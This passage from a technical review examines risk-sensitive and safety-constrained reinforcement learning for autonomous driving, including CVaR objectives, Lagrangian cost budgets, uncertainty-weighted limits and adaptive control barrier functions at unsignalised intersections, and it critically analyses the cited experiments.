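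An agent that is averse only to epistemic uncertainty should end up risk-neutral even in a random world. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show why with two objectives. Both use a utility function U that weighs low returns more heavily than high ones, and both average over the models M that the agent considers possible:

aleatoric: E[ E[U(Z) | M] ]

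epistemic: E[ U(E[Z | M]) ]

The utility function U(x) = e^(βx)/β is risk-averse for negative β. The aleatoric objective applies U to each individual return. The epistemic objective first averages the returns under each model, which averages out luck, and then applies U. With β = −1, the epistemic objective values A the same as a certain return of 8 and B the same as a certain return of about 5.1. The aleatoric objective values both the same as a certain return of −7.7. Once learning has left only one possible model, U no longer affects the epistemic ranking, because a higher mean always has a higher utility.

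Their experiments are consistent with this. In a task with a lot of randomness, the agent averse to epistemic risk behaved much like the risk-neutral one after training, while the agent averse to aleatoric risk behaved differently. In a task with little randomness, all the agents learned the same behaviour.

RACER's CVaR responds to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so training makes it match a risk-neutral objective only if no relevant randomness remains. Even if all the critics are accurate in situation A, CVaR(0.1) stays at −10. The two quantile agents' collision rates at the occluded intersection, 0.1% and 10.8%, also reflect a difference between objectives that training does not remove.

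Even in a random environment, the same action can be best under both the risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives, and agents with equal scores can have different policies. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) compared a risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral one in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, using a grid that represents problems such as managing ride services. The risk-averse agent did as well as the risk-neutral one under training conditions and better when conditions changed.

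More data can even make the agents' choices diverge. In a simulated driving task from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a 91-step shortcut passes through twelve hazardous cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, while a safe detour takes 136 steps. About 13.5% of trips along the shortcut end in a crash. The shortcut's mean return is still slightly higher than the detour's, 169.4 against 164, so the mean-maximising agent took the shortcut at every amount of data.

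A risk-averse agent that used its best estimate of the crash probability, without estimating epistemic uncertainty, at first took the shortcut like the risk-neutral agent because it had seen too few crashes. With 67 observations per cell, of which only 0.8 were expected to be crashes, it still drove straight through the hazard. At 90 observations per cell it did so in 73% of runs, and it drove safely only from 167 on. Another agent, which also allowed for crash probabilities that the data had not yet ruled out, drove safely throughout.

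### Fears that training never corrects

An agent's policy can also converge before its critics agree, because the policy determines what data the agent collects. Suppose the optimistic critics in situation B are right and the crossing is perfectly safe. A truck with α = 0.1 values the crossing at −10 and waiting at 5, so it waits. By the Bayesian calculation in the first section, five safe crossings would raise the CVaR of crossing to about 5.3, enough for the truck to start crossing, but it never makes the first one.

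A risk-neutral truck values the same crossing at 8, so it crosses, survives and learns that the optimistic predictions were right. The cautious truck waits forever, even though nothing in this world is random and both policies have converged. It needs another reason to explore, or data from someone else, such as its developers.

RACER's moving limit reduces this problem for speed. The car increases its speed in small steps toward the range it avoids and gathers data at the boundary. This works because speed is continuous, so a car that is safe at 2 m/s can try 2.1 m/s. A truck deciding whether to enter an intersection can't start with a similarly small step.

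The course of training can also make the cautious agent end up faster, as happened with RACER. The reward here is speed towards the goal, and RACER drove faster than SAC and rolled over less often, so its mean return was almost certainly higher. No policy can have a higher mean return than the best risk-neutral one, so SAC had probably fallen short of the best policy for its own objective. SAC's bonus for varied actions may explain part of the shortfall, but RACER itself was also faster at α = 0.1 than at the less cautious α = 1.

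Stachowicz and Levine hypothesize that a critic that has to fit many rare and very low returns from failures has less capacity left for ordinary driving, so fewer failures lead to better estimates earlier in training. They also suspect that SAC's squared-error loss contributes, because it is sensitive to such outliers. Their experiments don't test either explanation directly, for example by measuring the critics' errors in ordinary driving with and without crashes in the data. A simpler possible explanation is that a car that keeps rolling over spends more of its time getting back up to speed. They describe the final policies as converged, but SAC might still have caught up after the 250,000 steps they ran.

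The highway experiment of Eriksson and colleagues is consistent with this. Their most cautious agent had a mean return of 27.4, compared with 26.6 for the risk-neutral ensemble. They attribute this to a reward that already penalises unsafe driving, so an agent that avoids crashes also has a high mean return.

### Is driving nearly deterministic?

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that reinforcement learning should focus mostly on epistemic risk, especially in applications like autonomous driving, "where systems are nearly deterministic". If they are right, the lasting differences between risk-neutral and risk-sensitive drivers should be small, and most of the danger should disappear with more data. Their experiments can't settle this because none involves driving.

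The claim is most plausible for the vehicle itself. A truck's stopping distance follows from its speed and brakes, and an agent that gets this wrong needs better data. RACER's course also favours the claim because it has one car and no traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the main difficulty in off-road driving is the terrain, while driving on ordinary roads depends on interaction with traffic. Even so, Stachowicz and Levine find that epistemic uncertainty is the more important cause of failures only during training, and they write that aleatoric uncertainty dominates at convergence.

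Hidden traffic is a harder test for an agent averse only to epistemic risk. The truck at the occluded intersection had simple, predictable mechanics, and its agents trained until their policies converged, so such an agent would rank actions by their mean return. Like the risk-neutral agents, it would drive past the obstacle at full speed and collide in about one crossing in ten.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis could reply that an intersection with a hidden car and one without could count as two different models. They also study tasks in which the environment changes between episodes and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. They call this uncertainty epistemic, and in one such task only their epistemic method found a good risk-averse policy. Suppose the hidden car is there one time in ten and always causes a collision. With β = −1, the crossing has a value of 8 under the epistemic objective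 if M is the long-run frequency of hidden cars, but −7.7 if M specifies whether a car is there this time.

The second choice of M makes the truck cautious by classifying as epistemic an uncertainty that training cannot remove. Under this report's definitions, that uncertainty is aleatoric, so a developer who collected more data because it was labelled "epistemic" would gain nothing at that corner.

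A driver who has not yet decided whether to yield is even harder to model as deterministic. A roadside camera could reveal a hidden car, but it cannot show a decision the driver has not made, and that decision may depend on what the truck does next. Watching the driver for a few seconds may reveal whether he is generally patient or aggressive, but some uncertainty remains until he acts. Nearly deterministic behavior is also little reassurance for a fleet. If drivers behave predictably in 999 of 1,000 crossings, a truck that relies on this can still crash once in every 1,000.

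Later work by the same researchers is more cautious. In 2021, Eriksson, Dimitrakakis and colleagues described both kinds of uncertainty as important. Eriksson's 2022 thesis, *Risk-Averse Decision-Making under Parametric Uncertainty*, says only that aleatoric uncertainty in driving might not be so large, provided the dynamics of the world are known. In traffic, those dynamics include what other drivers will do. The thesis also mentions an extension to several interacting agents, in which uncertainty about the other agents resembles epistemic uncertainty. This is true of a driver's settled habits, which a car can learn by observation, but less so of a choice the driver has not yet made.

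## Limits on safety cost that account for uncertainty

RACER's moving limit applies to the car's speed. A developer may prefer to limit how often the car collides, for example to at most one in twenty simulated crossings. This limit can't be set directly for the truck agents from 2021, because their reward combines safety and speed. The developer has to choose a value of α, train the agent and then count the collisions.

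In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a safety cost c at every step in addition to the reward r. The aim is to find the policy with the highest mean return among those whose mean total cost stays within a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

If a collision costs 1, nothing else has a cost and we ignore discounting, then d is the highest acceptable collision rate.

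### The price of a collision

A common way to train such an agent is to turn the budget into a price. The agent maximises its mean return minus λ times its mean cost. The number λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of return that one unit of cost takes away. The program keeps adjusting it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[cost] − d))

The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while the agent is below it. The step size η determines how fast.

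In rounded figures, the truck at the occluded intersection earns a reward of 4 for crossing at full speed and collides 10% of the time. If it slows down, it earns 3 and almost never collides. The budget is a collision rate of 0.05, and η is 20. Training starts at λ = 0, so the truck drives at full speed and exceeds the budget by 0.05, and each update raises λ by 1. At λ = 10, the reward minus λ times the collision rate is about 3 at either speed. Once λ rises above 10, the truck slows down, its collision rate drops below the budget, and λ starts to fall again.

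Under this budget, the best policy is for the truck to drive at full speed in a randomly chosen half of its crossings. It then earns 3.5 on average and collides in 5% of all crossings, which uses the whole budget. The constraint limits how often the truck speeds past the building but doesn't make any single crossing safer. A required distance to other vehicles, by contrast, applies at every moment.

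### Rare trips with a very high cost

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent keeps its expected cost within a limit but exceeds that limit in most episodes. The agent has two steps. On each step it can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which brings neither. The limit is 1.95, and the agent moves with 90% probability each time. Even after it moves on the first step, its expected total cost is only 1.9. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, which brings the total cost to 2.

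That overrun is small, but a policy whose mean cost is within the limit can also have large ones. Suppose one policy causes a scrape with a cost of 1 on every tenth trip, and another causes a serious crash with a cost of 100 on every thousandth trip. Both have a mean cost of 0.1 per trip.

Yang and colleagues therefore cap the CVaR of cost. For returns, the worst outcomes are the lowest, but for costs they are the highest, so the integral covers the upper end of the distribution:

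CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₁₋ᵅ¹ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

At α = 1, this equals the mean. At α = 0.01, it is 1 for the policy that causes scrapes and 10 for the one that causes crashes, but at α = 0.1 it is 1 for both. The developer therefore has to choose an α small enough to match the rarity of the accident they are worried about.

If a collision always costs 1 and ends the trip, capping CVaR has the same effect as setting a lower limit on expected cost. With a collision rate p below α, the CVaR is p/α, so capping it at 0.05 with α = 0.1 is the same as capping the collision rate at 0.5%. CVaR becomes useful when accidents differ in severity, or when a cost adds up over a trip, such as the time spent too close to other vehicles.

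Worst-case soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2021, uses a second critic to learn the distribution of costs and replaces the mean with the CVaR of that distribution in the rule for λ. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazardous area, with a limit of 15 per episode. When the limit applied to the mean, the robot's average cost was 14.3, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8 and the rest about 0.1. When the limit applied to CVaR(0.1), the worst tenth averaged 14.3.

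Two results in this comparison are odd. With no limit, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of only 56.5, so the cap on the mean apparently made the worst episodes worse. A cap on CVaR(0.9) should have nearly the same effect as a cap on the mean, yet it reduced the average cost to 4.2. Each method had only three training runs, so a single badly trained robot that got stuck in the hazardous area could explain much of this.

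### When the price stops rising too early

The 2021 algorithm models the total cost with a normal distribution, as Tang and colleagues do for returns. At α = 0.1, CVaR is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. A crossing with a 10% chance of a collision has a mean cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the formula gives a CVaR of 0.63. The true CVaR is 1, because the worst 10% of outcomes are all collisions, each with a cost of 1. With a CVaR limit of 0.7, the algorithm would therefore allow this crossing even though its true CVaR is above the limit.

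*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares the normal distribution with an implicit quantile network like the one in the truck. In the hardest task, a small simulated car has to reach and press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects, with a limit of 25 on safety cost.

| Cost critic and limit | Mean cost | Mean of the worst half | Return |
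|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 201.1 | 247.1 | 21.4 |
| Normal distribution, cap on mean | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Normal distribution, cap on CVaR(0.5) | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantiles, cap on mean | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Quantiles, cap on CVaR(0.5) | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

Only the quantile critics kept the car within its cost limits, but it then achieved very little. With the normal distribution, λ settled at a small value even though the car was far over its limit. The critic underestimated the cost, so the program treated the policy as safe and stopped raising λ.

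The shape of the distribution can't be the whole explanation, because the normal critic also missed the cap on the mean by 40, and that cap doesn't depend on the tail. Its estimate of the mean cost must have been wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning quantiles improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they did not test this.

The multiplier depends on the cost critic's predictions, so even a CVaR cap is only as reliable as that critic. Yang and colleagues say they cannot ensure safety during training, and they leave using epistemic uncertainty for this purpose to future work.

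### Costs learned from other drivers

The designers defined the cost in these tests. Much of what counts as safe driving is hard to write down, so another approach is to infer it from how good drivers behave. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) does this while accounting for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The method alternates between training the agent under the current estimate of the constraint and updating that estimate. For the update, a network compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and revises its estimate of the probability that an action is permissible. The cost of the action is one minus that probability. If the agent earns extra reward by doing something the experts never do, the network learns to treat it as forbidden.

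For aleatoric uncertainty, a critic learns quantiles of the total cost, and the agent trains on the CVaR computed from them. The rule that adjusts λ uses the mean cost instead of the CVaR, but this makes little difference here because the budget is only 0.00000001, which is almost zero. When costs can't be negative, their mean is zero only if every cost is zero.

For epistemic uncertainty, Xu and Liu start from the mutual information between the network's weights and the unknown label, "permitted" or "forbidden". They approximate it by running the network several times with random parts switched off:

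mutual information ≈ H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even chance. The difference between the two terms distinguishes situation A from situation B in the first section, much as the law of total variance does. In A, all three predictions are 10%, so both terms are 0.47 bits and the difference is 0. In B, the predictions are 0%, 0% and 30%, so the terms are 0.47 and 0.29 bits and the difference is 0.18 bits.

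Xu and Liu use the mutual information to change how the network learns the constraint, not as a threshold while the car is driving. A second model generates additional trajectories that resemble those of the experts and the agent, and the training objective also encourages less confident predictions on unfamiliar trajectories. When the network's prediction is uncertain, it assigns a cost of around 0.5, which is far above the budget, so the constraint discourages the agent from following those trajectories.

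Generated trajectories can help the network interpolate between demonstrations, but they contain no new observations of the road. If no expert in the data encountered a speeding car, the generator has no information about how an expert would respond to one. Its trajectories may make the network's predictions smoother in that situation without making them more accurate.

The driving test uses a simulator built on recordings of German motorways. The car has to reach its destination without exceeding 40 m/s, and random noise disturbs its actions. In Xu and Liu's training curves, their agent earned the highest reward and kept the rate of speeding low. Of the four other methods, one broke the limit less often but drove too conservatively to earn much reward, and three broke it considerably more often. With a distance constraint added, Xu and Liu's agent earned less reward but still rarely violated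 either constraint.

A speed limit is a fairly easy constraint because the car can measure its own speed and the added noise comes from its own controls. It mainly needs to leave a small margin below 40 m/s. The test gives little evidence about constraints that depend on what other drivers will do.

The results on simulated robots were mixed. For a two-legged robot, the method reduced the violation rate to 7%, compared with 29% to 69% for the four alternatives. For a four-legged robot, the rate was 42%, higher than for three of the four alternatives, though the robot earned more reward. For a swimming robot, the rate was 86%, only slightly below the others.

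### Uncertainty that uses up the budget

Epistemic uncertainty can also enter the limit itself. The simplest rule adds the disagreement σ between several cost models to their average prediction, with a weight w:

expected cost + w · σ ≤ d

Suppose the budget for an action is 0.20, and two models predict costs of 0.05 and 0.25. Their average is 0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.10. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, the sum is 0.25, so the rule forbids the action. After more training, the models predict 0.13 and 0.17. The average is still 0.15, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, so the sum is 0.17 and the rule permits the action.

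The training has ruled out the pessimistic prediction of 0.25, which would have exceeded the budget, so there is no longer a reason to hold a reserve against it. If 0.15 is correct, the action had the same chance of a collision before the training, and the developer accepted that risk by setting the budget at 0.20.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving With Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents Lag-U, an algorithm that combines Lagrangian training with an adjustable limit on safety cost. It addresses safe agents that drive so conservatively that they hold up traffic, because they lack a measure of how confident to be in an action. Lag-U estimates epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble and uses the estimate during training to encourage exploration and adjust the limit. After training, high uncertainty can trigger a switch to a safer action. The abstract describes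 the adjustment only in words and reports better results than other safe learning methods, without giving figures.

Encouraging exploration and tightening a constraint seem to pull in opposite directions, since one makes uncertain actions more attractive and the other less. A simple objective, which is an illustration and not Lag-U's own formula, shows how they can coexist. Give the agent a bonus of b for each unit of uncertainty, and charge it λ for each unit of the left-hand side of the rule above. The net effect of uncertainty on an action's value is then

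(b − λw)σ

With b = 0.5 and w = 1, the agent seeks uncertainty when λ is below 0.5 and avoids it when λ is above 0.5. An agent well within its budget has a low λ, so it explores. Once its costs exceed the budget, λ rises and the agent returns to familiar behavior.

### A budget for fear

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, published in August, place predicted cost and uncertainty under a common limit. Several world models, networks that predict the next state and the safety cost, produce a signal called fear:

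F = β · predicted cost + (1 − β) · σ

A Lagrange multiplier keeps the average fear during training below a limit F₀. Since this limits only the average, a separate gate blocks individual actions by handing control to an expert (a person, a set of rules or another trained policy) whenever fear exceeds a threshold. The threshold drops when the world models have recently predicted badly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations.

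Hu and colleagues describe σ as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but they compute it by averaging the standard deviations that the world models predict. This average corresponds to the aleatoric term in the law of total variance and doesn't measure disagreement between the models' predicted means. If two models predict opposite outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0, σ is 0.

In the example with a budget of 0.20, the action became allowed once disagreement fell. With this σ, the action might stay forbidden permanently in random traffic, or be allowed immediately where the models make wrong predictions with high confidence. The threshold has a similar weakness because recent prediction errors also include randomness. An erratic driver causes large errors even for a model that has learned everything that can be learned about him.

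A limit on fear also limits cost only indirectly. Since σ can't be negative, an average fear of at most F₀ guarantees only that the average predicted cost is at most F₀/β, which is 0.4 when F₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.5. Giving more weight to uncertainty therefore loosens the limit on predicted cost, unless the developer also lowers F₀. The additive rule avoids this because any action it permits has an expected cost of at most d.

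The largest driving experiment used 500 scenes from Waymo's recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing. Hu and colleagues also made adversarial versions, in which surrounding vehicles behave more dangerously, for instance by cutting in.

| Test scenes | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, adversarial | Speed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| Earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
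| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

In the adversarial scenes, their agent had 70% fewer collisions than SAC and drove only about 5% slower, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by driving slowly. They also tested a small wheeled robot indoors, where it reached its goal in all 80 trials across four obstacle courses. A conventional planner succeeded in all 40 trials with stationary obstacles but only 18 of 40 with moving ones.

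Hu and colleagues didn't test a version without σ, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from it. They also don't report the values of β or F₀. Their agent also learned from the expert's interventions and received a penalty for each safety violation, large enough that any trajectory ending in a violation is worth less than any safe trajectory. The required penalty depends on how many steps in advance a collision becomes inevitable. By their formula, with γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of about 12 is enough for 10 steps, but 100 steps require about 176.

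In another experiment, the car trained for 1,000 episodes on one long route, then switched to a different route with unfamiliar vehicles such as buses and fire engines. Average fear and the number of expert takeovers rose immediately, then takeovers declined as the car adapted. A limit based on epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but predicted cost also falls when a car drives better, so the combined signal can't show whether the agent had become more certain or just safer.

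### Choosing the weight

Hu and colleagues note that with the multiplier, developers don't have to tune a fixed penalty by hand. But somebody still has to choose F₀ and β, or d and w in the additive rule. The budget d sets how much harm is acceptable, which is a question for regulators and the public as well as engineers. The weight w determines how much evidence the agent needs before it may act. In the example with two models, the agent trusts the pessimistic one when w = 1. At any weight below 0.5, the rule would have permitted the action before the extra training.

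A developer can choose w by comparing predictions with actual costs in situations the models haven't trained on. They could raise w until expected cost plus w · σ is at least the true average cost in, say, 95% of those situations. If disagreement is consistently half as large as the models' errors, a larger w corrects for that.

If all the models make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, so no weight on that disagreement can correct for it. The comparison reveals such a mistake only if it covers the situations in which the models make it.

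If disagreement is too high, on the other hand, no action fits the budget. Early in training, for example, disagreement may be 0.30 for every action, which exceeds a budget of 0.20 at a weight of 1. The multiplier then rises with every update because the agent cannot get under the budget. Eventually the penalty outweighs any reward, and the agent chooses whatever looks least uncertain, such as waiting at the line like the overcautious truck in the last section. Developers can avoid this by starting with a looser budget or, as in RACER, with actions they already know to be safe.

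Hu and colleagues acknowledge that failing sensors or highly unusual scenes can miscalibrate fear, so the expert takes over too late or unnecessarily. They describe their framework as a way to reduce risk while an agent adapts, and say it doesn't guarantee safety.

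## Safety margins that move with uncertainty at unsignalised intersections

A required distance can stop a single bad action, which a cost budget cannot. Engineers usually fix this distance in advance, but a distance large enough to guard against an agent's worst decisions also interferes with its best ones.

A group at Tongji University in Shanghai varies the strictness of the safety requirement with the agent's estimated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* presented the first version, USDC, in 2025. Li and colleagues presented an extended version, RUDC, in September 2026. In both, the agent controls the acceleration and steering of a simulated car as it crosses an intersection of four-lane roads without traffic lights. RUDC uses five quantile critics with resampled data and random prior networks, much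 like the truck's, and trains its policy on CVaR at α = 0.25.

### How a barrier corrects an action

A control barrier function is a quantity h that measures how much room the car has left. It is positive while the car keeps the required distance, zero at the boundary and negative when the car is too close. For two vehicles, Li and colleagues use

h = D² − d²

where D is the distance between their centres. The required distance d covers the size of both vehicles in the relevant direction plus a safety buffer. Points on the edge of the road have a similar function.

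A car that merely had to keep h above zero could race up to the boundary and then be unable to stop. The barrier therefore also limits how fast h may fall:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

With λ = 0.1, the rate in the main version of RUDC, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so if it starts positive it stays positive. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) state the continuous-time version as a theorem in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*. A controller that always obeys the rule never leaves the safe region, as long as the model of the vehicle is correct.

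Suppose a stationary car is straight ahead and d is 6 metres. With ten decisions per second, the rule makes the agent's car slow down gradually as it gets closer. The car can approach at up to 9.3 m/s when the cars' centres are 20 metres apart, 3.3 m/s at 10 metres and 1.8 m/s at 8 metres.

The agent controls acceleration, which affects the distance only through speed. The barrier must therefore account for how fast h is already falling. Li and colleagues test two ways to do this. RUDC-T predicts the next value of h from its current rate of change and the effect of the proposed acceleration. RUDC-E sets a joint condition on h and its first two derivatives.

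At every step, a small optimisation looks for the permitted action closest to the agent's choice:

minimise ½ (u − u_agent)ᵀ W (u − u_agent)

Here u contains the acceleration and a steering term, and W weights changes to each. The action must satisfy the barrier rule for every nearby vehicle and road edge and stay within the car's physical limits.

In the example, suppose the car is 10 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 3.4 m/s, which is slightly too fast. The rule requires it to brake at a rate of at least about 2.9 m/s². If the agent selects a braking rate of 1 m/s², the optimisation increases it to 2.9 m/s², but it would leave a rate of 4 m/s² unchanged.

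At 4 m/s, however, the rule would require braking at about 15 m/s², more than a car's brakes and tyres can normally deliver. No action then satisfies all the conditions, so the theorem no longer applies. This can happen if another car suddenly cuts in. Both Tongji papers acknowledge that physical limits can break the guarantee. RUDC also assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity when it predicts the next step, so the prediction can be wrong if a driver accelerates unexpectedly.

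### Adding a slack

RUDC adds two terms to the rule:

h(next, predicted) + ŵ + δ(σ) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now)

ŵ is a neural network's estimate of the error in the predicted h. When the prediction is too optimistic, ŵ is negative, which makes the rule stricter. The network was trained on 200,000 samples of random driving and predicted changes in h very accurately on similar data, but its accuracy is less certain in traffic that random driving rarely produces.

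The slack δ depends on the estimated total uncertainty σ. Li and colleagues define it with the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of that uncertainty, σ₉₅ and σ₉₇.₅, and a gain η:

δ = η(σ₉₅ − σ) if σ < σ₉₇.₅

δ = η(σ₉₅ − σ₉₇.₅) − 2η(σ − σ₉₇.₅) otherwise

The slack is positive below the 95th percentile, which relaxes the rule, and negative above it, which tightens the rule. The tightening is twice as steep beyond the 97.5th percentile.

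The paper does not report η, so the following figures are only illustrative. They use η = 0.05, σ₉₅ = 10 and σ₉₇.₅ = 12, and the same car moving at 3.4 m/s, 10 metres from an obstacle.

| Total uncertainty | Slack δ | Braking the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 m/s² |
| 10 | 0 | 2.9 m/s² |
| 12 | −0.1 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 14 | −0.3 | 6.0 m/s² |

Small slacks have large effects here because braking for one step, a tenth of a second, barely changes the distance.

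Developers who use percentiles don't have to choose an absolute threshold, which the truck's backup policy requires. But the percentiles depend on the traffic in which they were measured. If the software kept updating them in an unfamiliar city, high uncertainty would come to count as normal and the rule would relax again, even if the agent had learned nothing.

The 2025 version also tightened its rule as uncertainty rose, but it then used the critics' estimates to decide whether to apply the corrected action. The car took the agent's original action if the share of critics that estimated its CVaR to be at least as high as the corrected action's exceeded the percentile of the current uncertainty. With five critics, this required all five when uncertainty was at the 90th percentile, but only one when it was at the 10th.

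This vote can override the barrier, so if the critics make the same error with low uncertainty, the car can execute a forbidden action. The policy also learns to choose actions with a high CVaR, so the critics will tend to score its choice above the corrected action. The description of RUDC includes no such vote, so every action has to go through the optimisation, which gives the barrier more control over the final action than it had in USDC.

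### Ordinary traffic and a dense left turn

Li and colleagues tested RUDC on trips to random destinations in ordinary traffic (20 vehicles per kilometre) and on left turns across denser traffic (30 vehicles per kilometre). An episode counts as frozen if the car runs out of time because it has made too little progress. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

| Version | Success, ordinary | Frozen, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Success, dense | Frozen, dense | Violations, dense |
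|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDC-T | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| RUDC-E | 91.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 87.1% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| No barrier | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier, as in RUDC-T | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |

Adding the adaptive barrier roughly halves violations in both settings. In ordinary traffic, violations fall by 5.6 percentage points, but more than half of that drop is offset by a 3.1-point rise in frozen episodes, in which the car doesn't get across. The success rate rises only slightly, and in the dense test the gain is well within the variation between results. The reduction in violations is better supported, at least in ordinary traffic, where the standard deviations are 0.2 points with the barrier and 2.0 without it.

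Much of the improvement over simpler agents comes from the critics rather than the barrier. An agent with an ensemble of standard SAC critics and no barrier succeeded in 78.9% of ordinary episodes and had violations in 15.2%. Replacing those critics with RUDC's risk-sensitive quantile critics, still without a barrier, raised success to 89.4% and reduced violations to 10.1%. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier on safety cost succeeded in 74.5% and had violations in 12.4%.

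The fixed barrier's extreme result probably owes much to training, so it is weaker evidence for adaptive margins than it looks. The agent had to learn with the barrier active, and Li and colleagues explain that the car stayed nearly stationary and so never collected the varied experience it needed. The final figure therefore reflects both the agent's poor training and the barrier's strictness.

USDC's evaluation comes closer to measuring the filter alone, because it adds a fixed barrier to an agent that had already learned to drive. With that barrier, the car froze in 27.8% of episodes and collided in 2.8%. USDC froze in 4.7% and collided in 3.7%, while USDC without its barrier froze in 1.2% and collided in 10.5%. With the fixed barrier, the car froze in 48% of straight crossings but only 7.5% of right turns. The two papers use different traffic, so the gap between 27.8% and 86.2% isn't purely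 an effect of training, but an experienced agent evidently copes much better with a fixed barrier.

The comparison also favours RUDC because Li and colleagues tuned the barrier for the fewest violations, a criterion that a nearly stationary car satisfies easily. A larger λ would have let the car approach others faster. If the percentiles fit the test traffic, RUDC relaxes its rule about 95% of the time, so a fixed barrier with a constant slack, which the paper does not test, might have achieved much of the same improvement without estimating uncertainty.

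Even the fixed barrier allowed violations in 4.6% of ordinary episodes, although the car hardly moved. According to the theorem, there would be no collisions if its assumptions held. Some of these violations may be breaches of traffic rules, but others could come from drivers who change velocity or from situations where the car cannot brake hard enough.

### Three crashed cars in the way

In one left turn from the dense test, estimated uncertainty rose sharply in every version when the car entered the traffic. The agent without a barrier braked but still crashed. The agent with the fixed barrier missed its gaps, swerved to the right and ended up in a standoff with the other vehicles. RUDC-T found a gap and crossed.

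Li and colleagues then blocked the intersection with three stationary cars to simulate the aftermath of an accident, which they describe as rare in the training data. As RUDC-T approached, another vehicle turned right into the remaining space. Estimated uncertainty rose, the barrier corrected the agent more strongly, and the car braked, moved slowly around the crashed cars and gave way. Uncertainty then fell and the car accelerated. Uncertainty rose again when the third crashed car and another merging vehicle narrowed the exit, and the car steered left and got through.

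The design is meant to produce this behaviour, but the evidence is a single run, with no success rate and no fixed barrier for comparison. The uncertainty term may also not be responsible, because h falls whenever the car comes close to an obstacle, so even a barrier without that term would intervene more in a narrow gap.

Li and colleagues tested how sensitive the results were to α and the number of critics. With α = 1 the agent had more violations, and with a very small α it treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze. A small α also made the uncertainty estimates fluctuate more, so they chose 0.25 as a compromise. Going from three critics to five improved success and reduced violations, but seven or ten brought no consistent gain, and computation grew almost in proportion to the number of critics. With five critics, a decision took 22 milliseconds on average and always less than 60,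 well within the 100 available.

They report no such tests for η or the percentiles, which determine how much the margin moves, and they don't give the size of the safety buffer.

### How far the slack lets the car go

Li and colleagues write that their mechanism maintains safety guarantees, but under their rule these guarantees seem to weaken whenever the slack is positive.

Leave out the error estimate ŵ and suppose that δ stays constant. An agent that uses all the room it is given then follows

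h(next) = (1 − λ) · h(now) − δ

This settles at h = −δ/λ. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that is −2, below the safe boundary of 0. A car that starts 10 metres from the obstacle, where h is 64, can cross the boundary after 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds. It ends up 5.83 metres away instead of 6.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) derived the same limit for a different problem, unwanted disturbances to a vehicle's controls. With a disturbance term ι, a linear rule of rate λ guarantees only that h stays above −ι/λ. RUDC's slack is deliberate, but it enters the inequality in the same place as ι.

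Whether 17 centimetres matters depends on the safety buffer. With a buffer of half a metre, the two cars in the example would still not touch. RUDC-T also includes a fixed allowance for approximation error, about 0.1 at ten steps per second, and the slack must exceed this allowance before h can settle below zero. The slack may also shrink if uncertainty rises as the car gets closer. A negative slack keeps the car further away. At δ = −0.3, h settles at 3, which keeps the car about 24 centimetres outside the required distance.

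The larger worry is that the slack is greatest when estimated uncertainty is low. Low estimates mean that the critics agree and predict little spread, but they can do both and still be wrong. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the agent has no warning of its mistake.

A controller can also keep the boundary fixed and vary how strongly it compensates for disturbances. Strong compensation everywhere keeps the vehicle inside or close to the safe region but pushes it farther from the boundary than necessary. Alan and colleagues therefore let the compensation vary with h, so that it can be strong near the boundary and weak far from it, and used this to design a cruise controller for a heavy truck. RUDC's slack does not depend on h, so a confident agent gets as much extra room at the boundary as it does far away.

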